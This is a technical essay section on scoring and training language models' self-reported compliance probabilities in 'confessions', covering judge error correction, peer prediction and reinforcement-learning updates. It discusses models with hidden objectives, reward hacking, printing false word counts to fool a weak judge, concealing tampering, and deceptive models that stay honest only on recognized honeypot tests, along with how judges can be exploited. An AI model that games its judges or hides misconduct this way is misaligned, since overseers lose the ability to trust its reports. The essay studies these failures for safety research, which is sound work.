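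### Reports that change when the answer does not

The theory of scoring rules assumes that the model has one belief c about a given answer, but its stated probability depends partly on how someone asks for it.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* tests how the wording of a prompt affects the confidence that DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 report. The experimenters kept 99 trivia questions and each model's answers fixed, then asked for confidence again in two other ways. One prompt asked for the probability of being right on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other asked for the probability of being wrong, which they subtracted from one. The estimates moved by between 0.043 and 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8. If reviewers read every answer below that threshold, changing only the wording would change which answers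 they read.

No wording was best for both models. The 0-to-100 wording raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered Sonnet's from 0.959 to 0.927. These differences are uncertain because each model made fewer than ten errors. Still, they are a good reason to settle on one wording before training and to test the trained model with several wordings.

Different measures of confidence can also respond to different things. *Not One Belief* (2026) follows models through question-and-answer dialogues. P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones well at both points where the experimenters measured it. It hardly changed when they asked again or agreed with the model, and changed mainly when they contradicted the model with a wrong alternative. Stated confidence changed mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, where the number of turns explained more of the change than any evidence did. A confession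 comes a turn after the answer, so this kind of drift would distort it even if the model learned nothing in between.

Some models admit to faults they don't have. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked ordinary models 40 questions about each of four behaviors: inventing citations, steering users away from requests that could harm animals, flattering certain users' work and promoting themselves. The behaviors come from AuditBench, a collection of models deliberately trained to have hidden behaviors, but the ordinary models had never had this training. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed on 7 or 8 of the 40 questions about each behavior (17.5% to 20%). Two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters falsely confessed on none or one.

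Llama's answers about its objectives seemed to depend on the wording of the question. It answered yes when asked whether it had a "hidden objective" and no when asked about a "secret objective". A version that did have a hidden objective, to exploit the biases of the systems that score its answers, gave the same two answers. It answered no to 8 of 11 questions whose true answer was yes. It also falsely reported a secret objective to take over the world.

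The low rates for the Qwen models don't prove that they describe themselves more accurately. A model that denied every accusation would have a false-confession rate of zero, so a fair test also needs cases in which the accusation is true. The questions also concern general traits rather than a particular answer the model gave. The results do show that models can err in both directions. Correcting only for overconfidence could make a model like Llama worse, whereas a proper score penalizes both unwarranted admissions and unwarranted denials.

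### Predicting conduct in advance

*Strangers to Themselves* is the most detailed test so far of whether models can predict their own behavior. Its nine evaluations cover subjects including sycophancy, reward hacking, demographic bias and lying under pressure. The experimenters tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro). They ran the frontier models with and without reasoning.

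Each evaluation has several conditions, which for sycophancy are academic subjects. The experimenters measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. Llama-3.3-70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions did not rank the subjects.

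A positive correlation wouldn't be enough to show self-knowledge. All models might give way more often on the same subjects, and a model could then predict its own behavior well just by knowing how AI systems generally behave. The experimenters therefore asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". They also checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted the tested model's behavior.

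| What the model saw | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Showing a model the test questions improved its predictions, but asking it about itself did not. On average, a model's answers matched its own behavior (+0.27) hardly better than they matched other models' behavior (+0.25). A model also had no advantage in predicting itself when it was shown its own measured rates under other conditions. Its predictions then had a correlation of +0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached +0.28 from the same record.

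Similarity between the models does not fully explain why they predicted their own behavior poorly. On a test of capability, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to individual models, so there was little individual behavior to predict. But self-prediction was also poor on tests of whether agents follow company policies, where the figure reached about 97%. Those tests involve long interactions, and the model saw only the beginning, so some of that failure may reflect the difficulty of forecasting how a conversation will go.

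Asking about "you" consistently made the answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only a description put their own rate 0.15 lower, on average, than the rate for AI agents in general (for example, 25% instead of 40%). The gap shrank to 0.09 when the models saw the exact questions. On the capability test, where a high rate is good, models rated themselves higher than other agents.

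Larger models were not detectably better at reporting their own compliance. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' direct self-reports were better than the smaller models' by 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a small advantage is still possible. When the models could see the exact questions, the correlations were +0.36 for the frontier models and +0.32 for the smaller ones, but the frontier models did equally well when asked about AI agents in general. They seem to understand AI systems slightly better than the smaller models do, but not to have any better understanding of themselves in particular.

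The low correlations are only weak evidence about confessions, because even the models that saw the exact questions had no finished answer to examine. The flattering bias seems more likely to appear in confessions too, because a confessing model is also answering a question about itself. One could test this by comparing a model's answers to "did you comply?" and "does this answer comply?" on the same transcripts.

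### Predicting success and compliance

Models forecast their results on individual tasks somewhat better than their general conduct. Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict whether they would solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success. Newer and more capable models were not generally better forecasters, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell and ranking seemed to improve as general capability rose.

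Experiencing failure did not fully correct the models' overconfidence. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding jobs in a row, paying $1 for success and deducting $1 for failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, and told it the result of each job it accepted. By the ninth offer, every model still predicted success more than half the time on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless learned to accept only about half of the offers, because it was risk-averse and a small drop in its estimates was enough to change its choices.

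That experiment also gives some evidence that a stated probability reflects something like a belief. The models' decisions to accept or decline were broadly rational given their estimates, and they made bad choices because those estimates were too high. We would have little reason to expect this pattern if the estimates were unrelated to whatever guided the models' choices.

Kaddour and colleagues found that forecasts can be slightly better than reviews. Estimates made before any work on a patch had an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT and 0.64 for Claude, compared with 0.58 and 0.55 for reviewers who saw the finished patch. The differences are small and not statistically significant, but Gemini's was in the same direction. A plausible patch may reassure reviewers, so that they think less about how hard the task is. Doubts that arose during the work were little help in predicting failure. Claude's confidence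 fell in 97% of attempts, and the average drop was larger in successful attempts (0.46) than in failed ones (0.38).

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, could predict their own compliance. Each model rated from 0 to 9 how confident it was that it would follow a prompt's instructions. The test used 1,200 prompts per model, half of which the model followed. The ratings predicted compliance only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.549 and 0.518.

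Dong and colleagues also trained a linear probe on 400 other prompts, using each model's activations at the end of the prompt. The probe reached 0.757 and 0.759, so the activations contained information about future compliance that the models' stated confidence did not convey.

The same work shows why compliance is hard to forecast. In a pilot experiment with Qwen3-8B, changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many responses fail. Even if a model could accurately estimate how well it usually follows word limits, that estimate would not predict which of these prompts it would fail.

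### Training a model to predict itself

Binder and colleagues argued in *Looking Inward* (2025) that models can learn about themselves by introspection. They trained models to predict properties of their own responses to a prompt and took the results as evidence that a model has access to facts about itself that others lack.

*Strangers to Themselves* repeats this kind of training and reaches a more limited conclusion. The experimenters used 30,000 examples, each asking about some feature of the model's next response, such as its second word. On kinds of question left out of training, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's from 34.2% to 70.2%. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored about 43%. But the same models became hardly any better at predicting their general tendencies from a description. Llama's average correlation went from +0.18 to +0.19,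 and Qwen's from +0.13 to +0.20. A model can apparently learn to predict features of its next response without learning to predict how it usually behaves.

The experimenters also trained models on records of their own behavior. On new categories of question, this training raised the correlation between Llama's predictions of one measure of its tendency to agree and its actual behavior from +0.46 to +0.93. However, training also changed Llama's tendency to agree by an average of 0.27, while Gemma-4-31B's changed by only 0.05. A single round of training teaches a model how it behaved before that round, so the experimenters had to measure its behavior again afterward to find out how well it predicted its own behavior.

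Even a gain on the new behavior can overstate the improvement in self-knowledge. After training, Llama's self-reports on a test of demographic bias improved by 0.22. But a forecast based only on other models' behavior improved by 0.13 on the same test, because training had made Llama behave more like other models. Only the remaining 0.09 could count as better self-knowledge. The gains also didn't reliably carry over to other evaluations.

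As an explanation, *Strangers to Themselves* hypothesizes that when a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about the response it will give, so training only has to connect that information to the report. A rate across many situations isn't present in any single pass, so training can only teach it as a separate fact. If this is right, confessions are the kind of report that can draw on information the model already has, since each concerns one answer that is present in full. However, confession training changes parameters that also produce the main answers, so compliance can shift, and developers would need to measure it again after each round instead of relying on old labels.

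### Bias and missing information

Training on a score can correct a systematic bias in a model's estimates, but it can't make up for missing information unless the model has some way to get it. The experiments include examples of both problems.

DeepSeek Flash's confidence in its trivia answers was clearly biased low. When asked for a probability in a second request, it gave an average of 0.776, although 90.9% of its answers were right. Its average Brier score was −0.132, worse than the −0.083 it would have received by reporting 0.909 every time. Yet its AUROC was 0.920, so it ranked its answers very well. It only needed to raise its estimates, which a proper scoring rule would reward. Results from question answering suggest that training can make such corrections. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.036 for trained confidence, compared with 0.340 for P(True).

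GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of its patches were also biased, but fixing the bias wouldn't make them very useful. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts the stated probabilities into more realistic ones. This cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, a far bigger improvement than the bug hunt produced. The AUROC stayed at 0.58 because the curve keeps the estimates in the same order.

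GPT's average Brier score was −0.40, and reporting 35% for every patch would have scored −0.23. If the estimates for working and failed patches follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.58 would improve that constant-report score by only about 0.004. Correcting the bias could therefore recover roughly 0.18 of the 0.40 loss. The other 0.22 or so can't be recovered without better information about which patches work.

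A correction that consists mostly of learning an average also depends on the mix of tasks staying the same. Suppose a model learns to report 0.35 because that is its success rate on hard tasks, and a developer then gives it easier tasks, of which it completes 80%. If it keeps reporting 0.35, it will score −0.36 on average, against −0.16 for a model that reports 0.80. A model that can recognize its failures would be less affected by such a change, because its estimates depend on its answers as well as on the mix of tasks.

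A model with a low AUROC may still be able to get the information it needs to judge its compliance. Dong and colleagues trained probes that found a signal absent from the models' ratings, and the bug hunt seems to have uncovered some of Claude's failures. Hathidara's training also raised discrimination well above its starting level, although simple cues such as the step number accounted for part of the gain. In cases like these, training on a score might teach a model to use the information it already has or to look harder for its failures.

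Sometimes a model has information about its own compliance and withholds it. Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on activations recorded as a model answered the question "did you lie in the last message?" When a prompt had instructed the model to lie, the probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.81, compared with 0.50 for guessing. It fell to 0.65 for models that had learned to lie through fine-tuning. The first result suggests that a model can often represent its own dishonesty internally, but given the second, we should not assume that anyone can detect that representation reliably.

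Other errors are hard for a model to detect because it makes them consistently, so asking the question again can't expose them. In the trivia experiment, each model answered every question three more times. DeepSeek repeated the same wrong answer all three times for four of its nine errors, and Sonnet did so for two of its eight.

A model that consistently misreads an instruction won't discover the mistake by rereading its answer. If it always takes "a short summary" to allow 300 words, for example, it will judge that a 300-word summary complied. Training could still teach it that summaries of that length often fail, but only if the labels reflect what the instruction meant.

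## What the estimate is scored against: judges and their errors

Every source of the compliance label y either makes mistakes or covers only some instructions.

### Where labels come from

Programs give the most reliable verdicts on the instructions they can check. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The sample response ends with "A fox hops near a lone tree." A program can count the sentences and find the forbidden letter, but it can't judge the grammar as reliably.

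Programs can catch more violations when the developer plants tasks in which cheating leaves a trace, such as a coding problem with a second, hidden set of tests or an off-limits file that logs every access. This gives accurate labels even for serious misconduct, but only on the planted tasks. Barak and colleagues see an advantage in confession training because it doesn't need such "honeypot" datasets. A model trained only on them might learn to confess accurately only when a task looks like a safety test. Scored estimates have the same problem. The reported probability of compliance may also be too low in ordinary use, because planted tasks usually tempt the model to break its instructions.

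Human reviewers can label almost anything, but they are slow and they disagree. In *AgentCollabBench* (2026), two annotators judged whether an AI agent had violated a constraint in 75 cases and agreed on 89% of them. In *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of college students checked answers against lists of constraints. Their first-pass agreement was a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Wen and colleagues had already removed instructions with ambiguous constraints, so agreement on ordinary requests is probably lower.

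A judge model is cheap enough to label every answer, but it often misses violations. In MCJudgeBench, human annotators marked 555 of 653 constraints as satisfied, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 85% of the time. The most accurate judge tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time. When an answer only partly satisfied a constraint, judges more often marked it "yes" than "partial". When Lee and colleagues ran each judge five times on the same material, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave inconsistent verdicts on 15% of the constraints, and Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning on 3%.

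Wen and colleagues found the same weakness using the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of their judges, scored 0.91 at recognizing compliance but 0.68 at recognizing violations. People scored 0.92 and 0.74. Judges did best on numbers and formatting, which programs can often check, and worst on style and social situations. They also had more trouble with answers from stronger models. Newer judges should do better, but the answers they judge will also come from stronger models.

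### What a noisy judge elicits

Suppose a judge wrongly flags a compliant answer with probability a and misses a violation with probability b. Let z be its verdict, 1 for "complied" and 0 for "did not comply". If the developer uses z as the label, a strictly proper score rewards the model for reporting the probability that z = 1. An answer can get that verdict by complying and escaping a false flag, or by violating the instruction and slipping through, so the best report is

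r = (1 − a)c + b(1 − c).

With a = 0.05, b = 0.4 and c = 0.7, this is 0.665 + 0.12 = 0.785. A model certain that it broke the instruction should report 0.4, and one certain that it complied should report 0.95. These reports are honest forecasts of the judge's verdict, but a reader who takes them as probabilities of compliance will expect too few violations.

A good judge model might have error rates close to these. In Wen and colleagues' data, answers satisfied 74.6% of the constraints. At that rate, a judge with a = 0.05 and b = 0.4 would have F1 scores of 0.91 for compliance and 0.69 for violations, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. The comparison is rough because Wen and colleagues averaged their scores over separate examples.

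If a and b are the same for every answer, the judge's errors affect only calibration. The best report still rises with c, so the estimates keep their order, and a reviewer who starts with the lowest ones will check the same answers as before.

### Correcting the label

A developer who knows a and b can remove the distortion by replacing the verdict z with

y* = (z − b)/(1 − a − b).

This works if a + b is less than 1, that is, if the judge passes compliant answers more often than violations. If the answer complied, z averages 1 − a, so the corrected label y* averages (1 − a − b)/(1 − a − b) = 1. If it did not, z averages b and y* averages 0. The corrected label is therefore right on average, although it is never exactly 0 or 1 if the judge makes both kinds of error. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.4, it is 1.09 for an answer the judge passes and −0.73 for one the judge flags.

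Under the Brier score, the model now gets −(r − y*)², which expands to −r² + 2ry* − (y*)². Since y* averages c, the expected score is −r² + 2rc minus a term that does not depend on r. It is highest at r = c, as it was with true labels.

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a version for any strictly proper score. The model receives

y*·S(r, 1) + (1 − y*)·S(r, 0),

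which has the same expected value as the score against the true label. They borrowed the idea from research on training classifiers with noisy labels. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes applying it to forecasts about scientific claims, and identifies finding a substitute for the truth with known error rates as the remaining challenge.

The correction makes individual scores noisier. With true labels, an honest report of 0.7 gets −0.09 or −0.49 under the Brier score. With Liu and Chen's version and the judge above, it gets −0.05 or −0.78. Both pairs average −0.21, but the variance is about 2.7 times as large, so training would need about 2.7 times as many labels to estimate the average as precisely. The gap between the two scores is 1/(1 − a − b) times the gap with true labels, which is ten times for a judge that misses 80% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of compliant answers.

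### When the correction fails

The developer has to know the judge's error rates for the correction to work. Suppose the judge misses 40% of violations but the developer believes it misses 20%. The verdict is still "complied" with probability 0.785, so the corrected label averages (0.785 − 0.2)/0.75 = 0.78. The model then does best by reporting 0.78 instead of 0.7, so the correction has removed almost none of the bias.

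The usual way to measure a and b is to have people label a sample of the answers the judge has labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same correction to estimate the share of a model's answers that are right. In one of its examples, the judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, and it takes about 200 human labels to get a confidence interval narrower than 0.1. The correction assumes that the judge's error rates depend only on whether the answer is right, whichever model wrote it.

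Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether a judge's error rates stay the same across models. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from two models. The quantity 1 − a − b, where a and b are the judge's two error rates, measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. It was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Using the same error rates for different models can lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better. A model in training changes slightly with every update, and training may teach it to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts. Error rates measured at the start could soon be wrong, so the developer would need fresh human labels throughout training.

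The correction also fails when the model can predict the judge's errors on particular answers. Suppose the model correctly predicts that the chef's letter breaks the instruction, so c = 0, and that the false word counts will get past the judge 95% of the time. Without the correction, the model's best report is 0.95. With the correction, the label averages (0.95 − 0.4)/0.55 = 1, so the best report is 1, or certain compliance. This happens because the correction uses a 40% pass rate for all violations, while this one passes 95% of the time.

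The log score makes this worse because, when the judge passes the answer, the corrected score includes the term −0.09·ln(1 − r), which grows without limit as r approaches 1. If a model assigns a probability above 0.95 to the judge passing an answer, it can raise its expected score without limit by reporting r closer to 1. The Brier score remains bounded, which is another reason to prefer it.

### Estimating errors from agreement

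Liu and Chen show that a developer can estimate judges' error rates without any true labels by comparing several judges. Suppose three judges have the same error rates, and their errors are independent given whether the answer complied. The developer records how often a given judge passes an answer, how often a given pair both pass it, and how often all three do. If 80% of answers comply, and each judge fails compliant answers at rate a = 0.05 and passes violating ones at rate b = 0.4, these frequencies are 84%, 75.4% and 69.9%. Only one combination of compliance rate and error rates produces them, provided the developer knows whether compliance is more common than violation.

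This method fails when judges tend to make the same errors. If three copies of one model always gave the same verdict, all three frequencies would be 84%, and the equations would imply that the judges never err and that 84% of answers comply. Repeated runs of one judge remove only its random errors. When Wen and colleagues took the majority of several verdicts from the judge GLM-4.6, the correlation between its rankings and the human ones rose from 0.42 with one verdict to 0.48 with five, and more verdicts did not raise it further. Separate human judges reached 0.76.

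Peer prediction rewards a participant according to how well its answer helps predict what others say, without needing the label. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used a small "expert" model to predict one participant's answer, first without seeing a second participant's answer and then after reading it. The second participant's reward was the increase in the log-probability that the expert gave to the first participant's answer.

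Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on deceptive answers and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used to compute the scores had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from an ordinary judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well. The result suggests that weak models can supervise stronger ones, at least on questions that several participants can answer.

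It is less clear that peer prediction would work for compliance. In theory, no participant gains by lying alone if the others are honest, but this result does not cover collusion. Liu and Chen cite experiments in which people settled on dishonest arrangements more often than on the honest one. Copies of the same model might also agree because they misread an instruction in the same way, and peer prediction would reward the misreading. And if only the model that wrote an answer has the information that a figure was made up, reporting this honestly would do little to predict its peers' assessments.

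### Why confessions could do without true labels

Barak and colleagues explain why honesty can be the "path of least resistance" for a model even when the judge has no true labels. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, so cheating has the higher expected reward for the main answer. When the model is then asked whether it cheated, it can deny it, which might again fool the judge half the time, or it can show how it cheated. Honesty has the higher expected reward if the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time.

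Admissions should have better odds because a judge can check one specific claim more easily than search a whole answer for every possible error. The argument therefore holds even if the judge makes many mistakes, as long as it makes fewer when given an honest account.

OpenAI tested this in the word-count experiment that produced the chef's letter, where a model that was bad at counting judged both the main answers and the confessions. As the model being trained learned to print false word counts, the judge got worse at spotting violations. The judge's accuracy scores for the answers rose while a stronger evaluator's scores fell. Training on the same judge's rewards still made the confessions more honest.

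This is good evidence for the argument in cases where a judge can confirm a violation once someone points it out. For example, a weak judge may fail to count every sentence in a letter but still be able to count the words in one sentence. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the judge can't recognize the violation even with help.

The argument that the judge rewards honesty in OpenAI's scheme does not carry over to a bare number, which gives the judge nothing to check. Suppose the judge reads only the letter and passes it half the time, while the model knows that the letter breaks the instruction. Under the Brier score, an honest report of 0 has an expected score of −0.5, while a misleading report of 0.5 has a higher expected score of −0.25.

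One solution is to let the judge read the written confession before it gives its verdict. If the model points to a sentence with the wrong number of words, the judge will almost certainly find a violation, so a report of 0 scores close to 0, the maximum. But this lets the model influence its own label. If the judge believed every admission, a model with c = 0.7 could invent a violation, report 0 and score 0 instead of the −0.21 it would expect from an honest report. It would be safer to use the confession only to decide what to check. A program could count the words in the sentence the model named, and the developer could take the label from that count.

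### Violations that a judge cannot recognize

Barak, Wu and colleagues also posted their essay on the online forum LessWrong, where one commenter accepted the argument for current models but doubted that it would hold for much stronger ones. The commenter worried about misconduct that people would find hard to notice, such as tampering with the measurements used to evaluate the model's work. The model's confession might match what a person would have concluded from the easily visible signs, and checking it would be as hard as checking the original work.

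Scoring a model's compliance estimate against a judge's verdict is a version of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it knows when its overseers can't check. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond that people watch through a camera. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the people will label the diamond safe, and training on their labels will reward the AI for predicting what the camera will lead them to believe. Similarly, the compliance estimate with the best expected score is the probability that the judge will say the model complied, even if the model knows the judge will be wrong.

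Another comment in the discussion applied the objection to OpenAI's reward. Suppose the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing some subtle tampering unaided, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it inaccurate. The model then gets a higher reward if it mentions a few minor faults and leaves out the tampering.

In defense of the approach, one reply argued that a model that cannot predict the judge perfectly is safer confessing, because it can supply evidence that the judge will almost certainly accept. One of the essay's authors said that they were exploring ways to give the judge more computation than the model it judges, and were adding a heavy penalty for failing to report any tampering or difficult judgement call. Another participant suggested planting subtle cheats that the developer knows about in advance, so that the judge can reward the model for reporting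 them. The first commenter replied that a capable, deceptive model might recognize the planted cases and be honest only in those.

These replies are somewhat persuasive for written confessions, but the first two help little when the report is a scored number. If the judge detects a violation with probability d, the model's best report is 1 − d. With d = 0.001 that is 0.999, so a small risk of detection barely changes the estimate. A heavier penalty doesn't help either. Multiplying a proper score by ten leaves the best report unchanged, and penalizing only one kind of error would make the score improper. Giving the judge more computation helps only as far as it raises d.

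A developer can get more from a small number of accurate labels by scoring against them alone. Suppose careful reviewers check a random 5% of answers and the developer scores only those estimates. The model's report can't depend on which answers they will check, so its expected score is 0.05 times the score against the reviewers' labels. If those labels are accurate, its best report is c. Adding the cheap judge's verdicts on the other 95% would move the best report away from c. For the letter that the judge wrongly passes 95% of the time, it would rise from 0 to 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

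Random checks still work only if reviewers can recognize a violation when they look closely. For misconduct that nobody can recognize, accurate labels come only from planted cases, and the developer has to hope that the model's honesty on those cases carries over to cases that weren't planted.

### When reviewers disagree

So far we have assumed that an answer either complies or doesn't, even when the judge can't tell which. With a vague instruction, there may be no fact about whether the answer complies. If six readers in ten would accept a 220-word summary as "short", the developer has to decide what y means before anyone can say whether an estimate is right.

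The simplest choice is to use the verdict of one randomly chosen reader. The model's best report is then 0.6, the chance that a random reader would accept the summary. The developer can also score the report against the share of ten readers who accept. Under the Brier score, the best report is still 0.6, and the label has a tenth of the variance. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) developed a quadratic score of this type in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, which compares a forecast with a proxy for the outcome.

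Scoring against the majority verdict changes what the estimate means. If each reader accepts the summary with probability 0.6, a majority of three accepts it 65% of the time, a majority of nine 73% and a majority of 101 about 98%. A model trained on the verdicts of large panels should therefore report near certainty about a summary that four readers in ten would reject. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) reports that Witkowski and colleagues recommended a proxy that pushes the average forecast toward 0 or 1. Doing so makes sense for an event that will or won't happen, but here it would hide the disagreement that the estimate should convey.

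The right judge depends on who will use the estimate. For an ordinary request to be "short", the person who made it is the best judge of what it meant, and a random reader is a reasonable substitute. For a company policy, the label should come from whoever has the authority to interpret it, even if most readers would read it differently. The model's estimate then includes its uncertainty about that ruling. The developer could instead write a definition, such as "short means under 150 words", and have a program apply it. This removes nearly all the noise from the label, but the model will learn to predict compliance with the definition, so a user who wanted two sentences will still get a misleading estimate.

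The developer also has to decide how to label partial compliance. If an answer that meets half of a requirement is labeled 0.5, a report of 0.5 could mean that the answer certainly met half of the requirement or that it had an even chance of meeting all of it. Counting partial compliance as a violation makes the report a probability of full compliance, and details about how much of the requirement the answer met can go in the written analysis.

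The written analysis is also the best place to report the ambiguity. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the essay's authors gave the example of a safety policy that leaves it unclear whether the model should refuse a request. The right answer may be hard to determine, but the model should say so clearly in its confession. A judge can reward that without deciding what the policy requires, whereas a scoring rule can't score the estimate until someone decides.

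## Turning the score into a training update

Once the developer has a label for an answer, they must use the score to update the model's parameters. The training method matters because one popular method rewards overconfidence even when the score is strictly proper.

### One training step

Suppose a user asks a model to fix a bug without editing the test files. After the model answers, the developer requests a confession that includes the usual written analysis and a probability of compliance for each requirement. The developer samples several confessions about the same answer. A program reads the probability r from each one and gives a fixed penalty to any that lacks a valid number. The developer then determines y by checking whether the test files changed, and computes the scores.

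Say that four confessions give the requirement about test files probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and that the model did edit a test. Their Brier scores are −0.36, −0.64, −0.81 and −0.81, with an average of −0.655. The advantage of a confession is its score minus that average, so the four advantages are +0.295, +0.015, −0.155 and −0.155. Training moves the parameters in the direction

Σ (advantage of confession i) × ∇ log P(confession i | task, answer),

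where ∇ log P is the direction that raises the probability of that confession fastest. The model becomes more likely to report 0.6 in such cases and less likely to report 0.9.

If the model had left the tests alone, the advantages would have been −0.105, +0.015, +0.045 and +0.045, and training would have favored the report of 0.9. A single label, whether 0 or 1, always favors the report closest to it. The honest report scores best only on average, over many answers with the same apparent chance of complying. If 70% of those answers comply, the average advantage is +0.015 for reports of 0.6 and 0.8, which are equally far from 0.7, and −0.015 for 0.9.

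The sum contains only the confession's tokens (the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time). The answer is part of the context, but this update doesn't reward or penalize the model for writing it. This is how the update implements reward separation. The answer's reward goes into a separate sum.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested a very similar procedure on factual questions. The table shows what would be new if a developer used it for compliance.

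| Step | What researchers have tested | What compliance estimates would add |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the answer, then request a report | OpenAI did this for confessions, Bani-Harouni and colleagues for stated confidence | Nothing |
| Read r from the report | Bani-Harouni and colleagues and *Beyond Binary Rewards* did this for confidence in an answer | A probability for each requirement |
| Obtain y | Both compared answers with an answer key | A verdict on whether the answer complied |
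| Compute a proper score | Both used one as a training reward | Using it in a confession, where OpenAI used a reward model's grade |
| Update only the report | Bani-Harouni and colleagues optimized only the confidence, and OpenAI applied the confession's reward only to the confession | Training the written analysis and several probabilities together |

When a confession covers twenty requirements, a single total score would reward or penalize each probability partly for the accuracy of the other nineteen. A developer could avoid this by scoring each requirement separately and applying each score only to the tokens that discuss and rate that requirement. This is also an adaptation, and nobody appears to have tested it on confessions.

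### Training only the stated confidence

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions. The model answered each question, then rated its confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step. The reward was a clipped log score, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Unreadable ratings received a 3-point penalty. Training used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which subtracts a learned prediction of the reward from the actual reward, instead of subtracting a group average.

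On TriviaQA, the ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.02 and the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Before training, the model rated most answers 8 or higher, and afterward its ratings covered a wider range. Its accuracy stayed at 63.1%, so training the confidence did not noticeably disturb the answers. In tests on four other models, accuracy rose or fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. This is encouraging for confessions, which, like the confidence ratings, come from the same parameters as the answers.

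Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained on questions with several correct answers, where the model had to rate each answer it gave, much as a confession might rate several requirements. The ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.08, but the AUROC rose only from 0.60 to 0.69, so the model learned to estimate how often its answers were right much better than it learned to tell right answers from wrong ones.

To score compliance this way, a developer could keep the procedure and replace the answer key with compliance labels. The rating scale would need more thought, because it has no value between 9 and 10, and 10 means certainty. A model that complies 99 times in 100 couldn't report that rate accurately.

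### Training the answer and the confidence together

*Beyond Binary Rewards* calls its method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). In one response, the model reasons about a question, answers it, analyzes its uncertainty and states a confidence. The whole response gets one reward, which is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for an incorrect one, plus the Brier score of the confidence. A separate reward encourages the right format.

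The MIT researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had good reason to doubt its answer. The model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, an AUROC of 0.69 and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37, 0.50 and 63.0% for the same model trained on correctness alone. In a separate run on mathematics, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost the same accuracy.

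The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar tasks. On six other datasets, the model trained on HotpotQA had an average ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on correctness alone. An average gap of 21 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy would still mislead a reader.

The written analysis contributed to these results. When the researchers told the trained model to skip it, the ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding an analysis to the model trained only on correctness lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. So most of the benefit came from the reward, but the analysis in a confession should probably still come before the number, and the score should be used to train both.

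If r is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the combined reward simplifies to 2ry − r², the total value of the bets at every cutoff described earlier. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) treats each bet as a decision whether to use the answer or abstain. Because the reward averages over all cutoffs, the developer doesn't need to know in advance how cautious each user will be. For a confession, the Brier score alone gives the same incentive as the combined reward, because y is already fixed when the model writes the confession.

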